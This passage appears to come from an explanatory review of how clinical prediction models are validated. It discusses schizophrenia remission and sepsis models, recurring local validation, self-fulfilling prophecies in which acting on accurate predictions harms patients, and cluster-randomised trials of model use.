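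Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, suggest the simpler explanation that 217 inputs were too many for so few patients. They took 18 trials, including the original five, and mixed the patients at random so that differences between trials could not account for a poor result. With 33 inputs, a penalised regression had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 inputs of random numbers lowered this to 0.54, the same as in the pooled test by Chekroud and colleagues.

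This shows that useless inputs could have caused the failure, but it does not prove that they did. The five results from the original pooled test were within the range Hieronymus and colleagues would have expected with or without the random inputs. Too many inputs should also have lowered the figure for held-out patients, so they do not fully explain why performance fell from 0.60 in those patients to 0.54 in other trials. But the 0.60 was probably a little high, because Chekroud and colleagues used the same held-out patients to choose the best of 400 settings and to measure performance.

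The better evidence comes from testing models on whole trials left out of training. Hieronymus and colleagues combined five methods, trained them with the 33 inputs on 17 trials at a time, and tested them on the remaining one. In 16 of the 18 cases, the result was within the range expected if the trials did not differ. In three further trials not used in training, balanced accuracy reached 0.68. However, they had chosen the 33 inputs partly because these had looked promising in preliminary analyses. All 21 trials also tested risperidone or its close relative paliperidone, so the models might do worse with other drugs.

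*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also reports models that worked outside the data they were trained on. Models trained on people with established schizophrenia predicted remission in people with a first episode of psychosis, and vice versa, with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.66.

Even 0.68 is modest. In the three further trials, 39% of patients went into remission. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.68, only 58% of the patients for whom the model predicted remission would achieve it.

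The external test by Chekroud and colleagues showed that their models were not ready for patients, but it could not show why the models failed. The reason affects what developers should do next. If the models had too many inputs, developers can remove some. If the trials really do differ too much, a model may need data that nobody has collected.

### A US sepsis model in Berlin

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used public US dataset. Every hour, the network estimates whether an intensive care patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out US patients and 0.67 on 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units in Berlin.

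On a ward, the drop would mean more false alarms. Suppose a unit has 20 patients without sepsis, sets the alarm to a sensitivity of 80%, and silences it for four hours after each alert. At the study's alarm rates, staff would get about 29 false alarms a day in the US hospital and 67 in Berlin. The network had a modest net benefit in the US data at low thresholds, but a limited one in Berlin.

However, more than a third of the drop came from the test's design. Patients without sepsis are usually getting better in the hours before they leave intensive care, so a model can easily classify them as low risk. When Do and colleagues cut off those patients' records at the time when a comparable patient had developed sepsis, the US figure fell by 0.06, but the Berlin figure hardly changed. This narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.11, close to the drops of 0.07 to 0.10 that an earlier study had found in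 three other datasets. Do and colleagues still prefer to include the later hours, because a model in real use would be running then too.

Other choices also changed the Berlin AUROC. Using one prediction per patient, six hours before sepsis or the end of the record, gave 0.61. Using each patient's highest score and matching the length of the records gave about 0.75. An AUROC from outside patients depends on the test as well as the model, so two published figures may not be comparable even if both come from external validations.

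The definition of sepsis also differed. The Berlin dataset had no results from bacterial cultures, so the researchers assumed an infection if a patient had received antibiotics for at least three days. Some of the network's apparent mistakes may have been errors in this label. The network's inputs also recorded which tests were missing, and that pattern could have reflected the habits of US doctors. Do and colleagues list such differences as possible causes but do not separate their effects.

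Outsiders cannot easily investigate either. The code is public, but data protection rules and the hospital's policies currently keep the Berlin records inside the hospital.

### Testing each model where it will be used

Youssef and colleagues propose replacing external validation with "recurring local validation", in which each hospital repeatedly tests a model on its own patients. *Nature Medicine* published a version of their argument as *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023). They borrow the idea from the software industry, where engineers routinely monitor machine-learning models after release.

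A hospital would first run the model on its past records. It would then run the model in "silent mode", scoring current patients without showing anyone the scores, and compare the scores with what happened to those patients. Next it would adjust the model to the local data and put it into use. Staff would then keep checking and updating it.

The case for this is strongest when a model's inputs reflect how a hospital works, such as the timing of doctors' test orders. Youssef and colleagues doubt that such a model should work everywhere. If a model that predicts readmission did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know why. Epic's decision to tune its second sepsis model at each hospital fits their proposal, and the first model's results support it because they varied widely between sites.

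They go further and suggest that external validation "may not even be necessary". Marconi and Cabitza (2025), by contrast, call it essential for reliability across clinical settings and want it to become a benchmark for publication. Van Calster and colleagues are in between, since they ask for tests at many sites as well as a local one.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere and tests it unchanged on its own patients is doing an external validation, in the setting most relevant to it. It cannot test every model on the market, so results from other hospitals help it decide which ones are worth testing locally.

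Small hospitals would also have too few deaths to test a model precisely in each group of patients. If the 50 deaths at the invented surgical hospital were spread evenly over five levels of deprivation, an O/E ratio of exactly 1 at each level would have a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.86. The hospital could collect data for several more years, but by then the model might have drifted. Local tests are therefore weakest at finding errors in particular groups, where the large external studies of heart-risk scores did much better.

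### Predictions that make themselves true

Once doctors act on a model, its accuracy becomes harder to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

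In a version of the example with invented numbers, there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing ones. The model predicts a 40% risk of death for slow-growing tumours and 60% for fast-growing ones, and both predictions are exactly right while everyone gets radiotherapy.

| | Deaths, slow-growing | Deaths, fast-growing | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
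| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with a predicted risk below 50% get it | 40 | 80 | 0.71 |

Using the model has caused 20 extra deaths, yet its AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71. It ranks patients better because the patients it predicted would die now die more often. Inspecting the model would not reveal the problem, because it links fast-growing tumours to higher risk, and they really are more dangerous.

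A calibration check does reveal a problem here, because the O/E ratio for fast-growing tumours is now 1.33. But an analyst could easily conclude that the model had underestimated the risk and raise the prediction from 60% to 80%. The updated model would be perfectly calibrated, retain the higher AUROC, and give doctors an even stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how retraining could make a low survival prediction permanent. In their hypothetical case, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so patients like this one go without it and die. When developers retrain the model on the new records,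 the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%. ECMO might improve, but the hospital would never find out whether it could help these patients. This is a serious problem for recurring local validation, which relies on regular updates from a hospital's own data.

External validation can also make a helpful model look bad. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure in one group of 100 patients and a 10% risk in another group of 100. Doctors start treating the first group early, which prevents half of its cases. The O/E ratio in that group falls to 0.5, and the AUROC across both groups drops from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off, even though its predictions had helped doctors prevent 20 cases.

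Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting.

| Who gets treatment with the model | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

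The table assumes that the model has a single yes-or-no input, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking whether a model already in use may have done harm.

They also prove that, in this setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if using it has not changed how often the predicted outcome occurs. Their claim that such a model is useless for decisions is too strong. If the hospital had stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours instead, the same number of patients would have died, the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects. The proof does show that stable calibration after launch is no evidence that a model is saving lives.

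### Trials of using a model

A silent trial would not have detected the radiotherapy problem. It hides the scores from doctors, so it can measure accuracy on current patients without the scores affecting their care. For the same reason, it cannot show what happens when doctors act on the scores. Before the hospital changed its policy, a silent trial would have found perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.60.

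Comparing death rates before and after the launch would be better, but other changes in care at the same time could hide or mimic the model's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals get the model, then compare their patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, with 200 patients in each group, 100 would die without the model and 120 with it. The trial would count those deaths directly, without relying on an AUROC.

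Even so, a trial of that size could barely distinguish the difference from chance, and it would need more patients to allow for similarities between those treated by the same doctor. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials are expensive and can take years, during which the model may go out of date. The result also may not apply at hospitals that treat different patients or respond to the model differently. Running a new trial after every update would be unrealistic.

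Hospitals therefore still need to monitor models between trials, and for more than accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that guidance from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency focuses mainly on monitoring predictive performance, and they suggest that hospitals should, in some cases, also have to track patients' outcomes and changes in who gets treatment. In the radiotherapy example, a simple count would have shown that patients with fast-growing tumours had stopped getting radiotherapy and were dying more often.

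Balcarcel and colleagues would also measure how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it and the predicted events become rarer, the apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign of success. If they mostly ignore it, the model is unlikely to have caused any improvement or decline.
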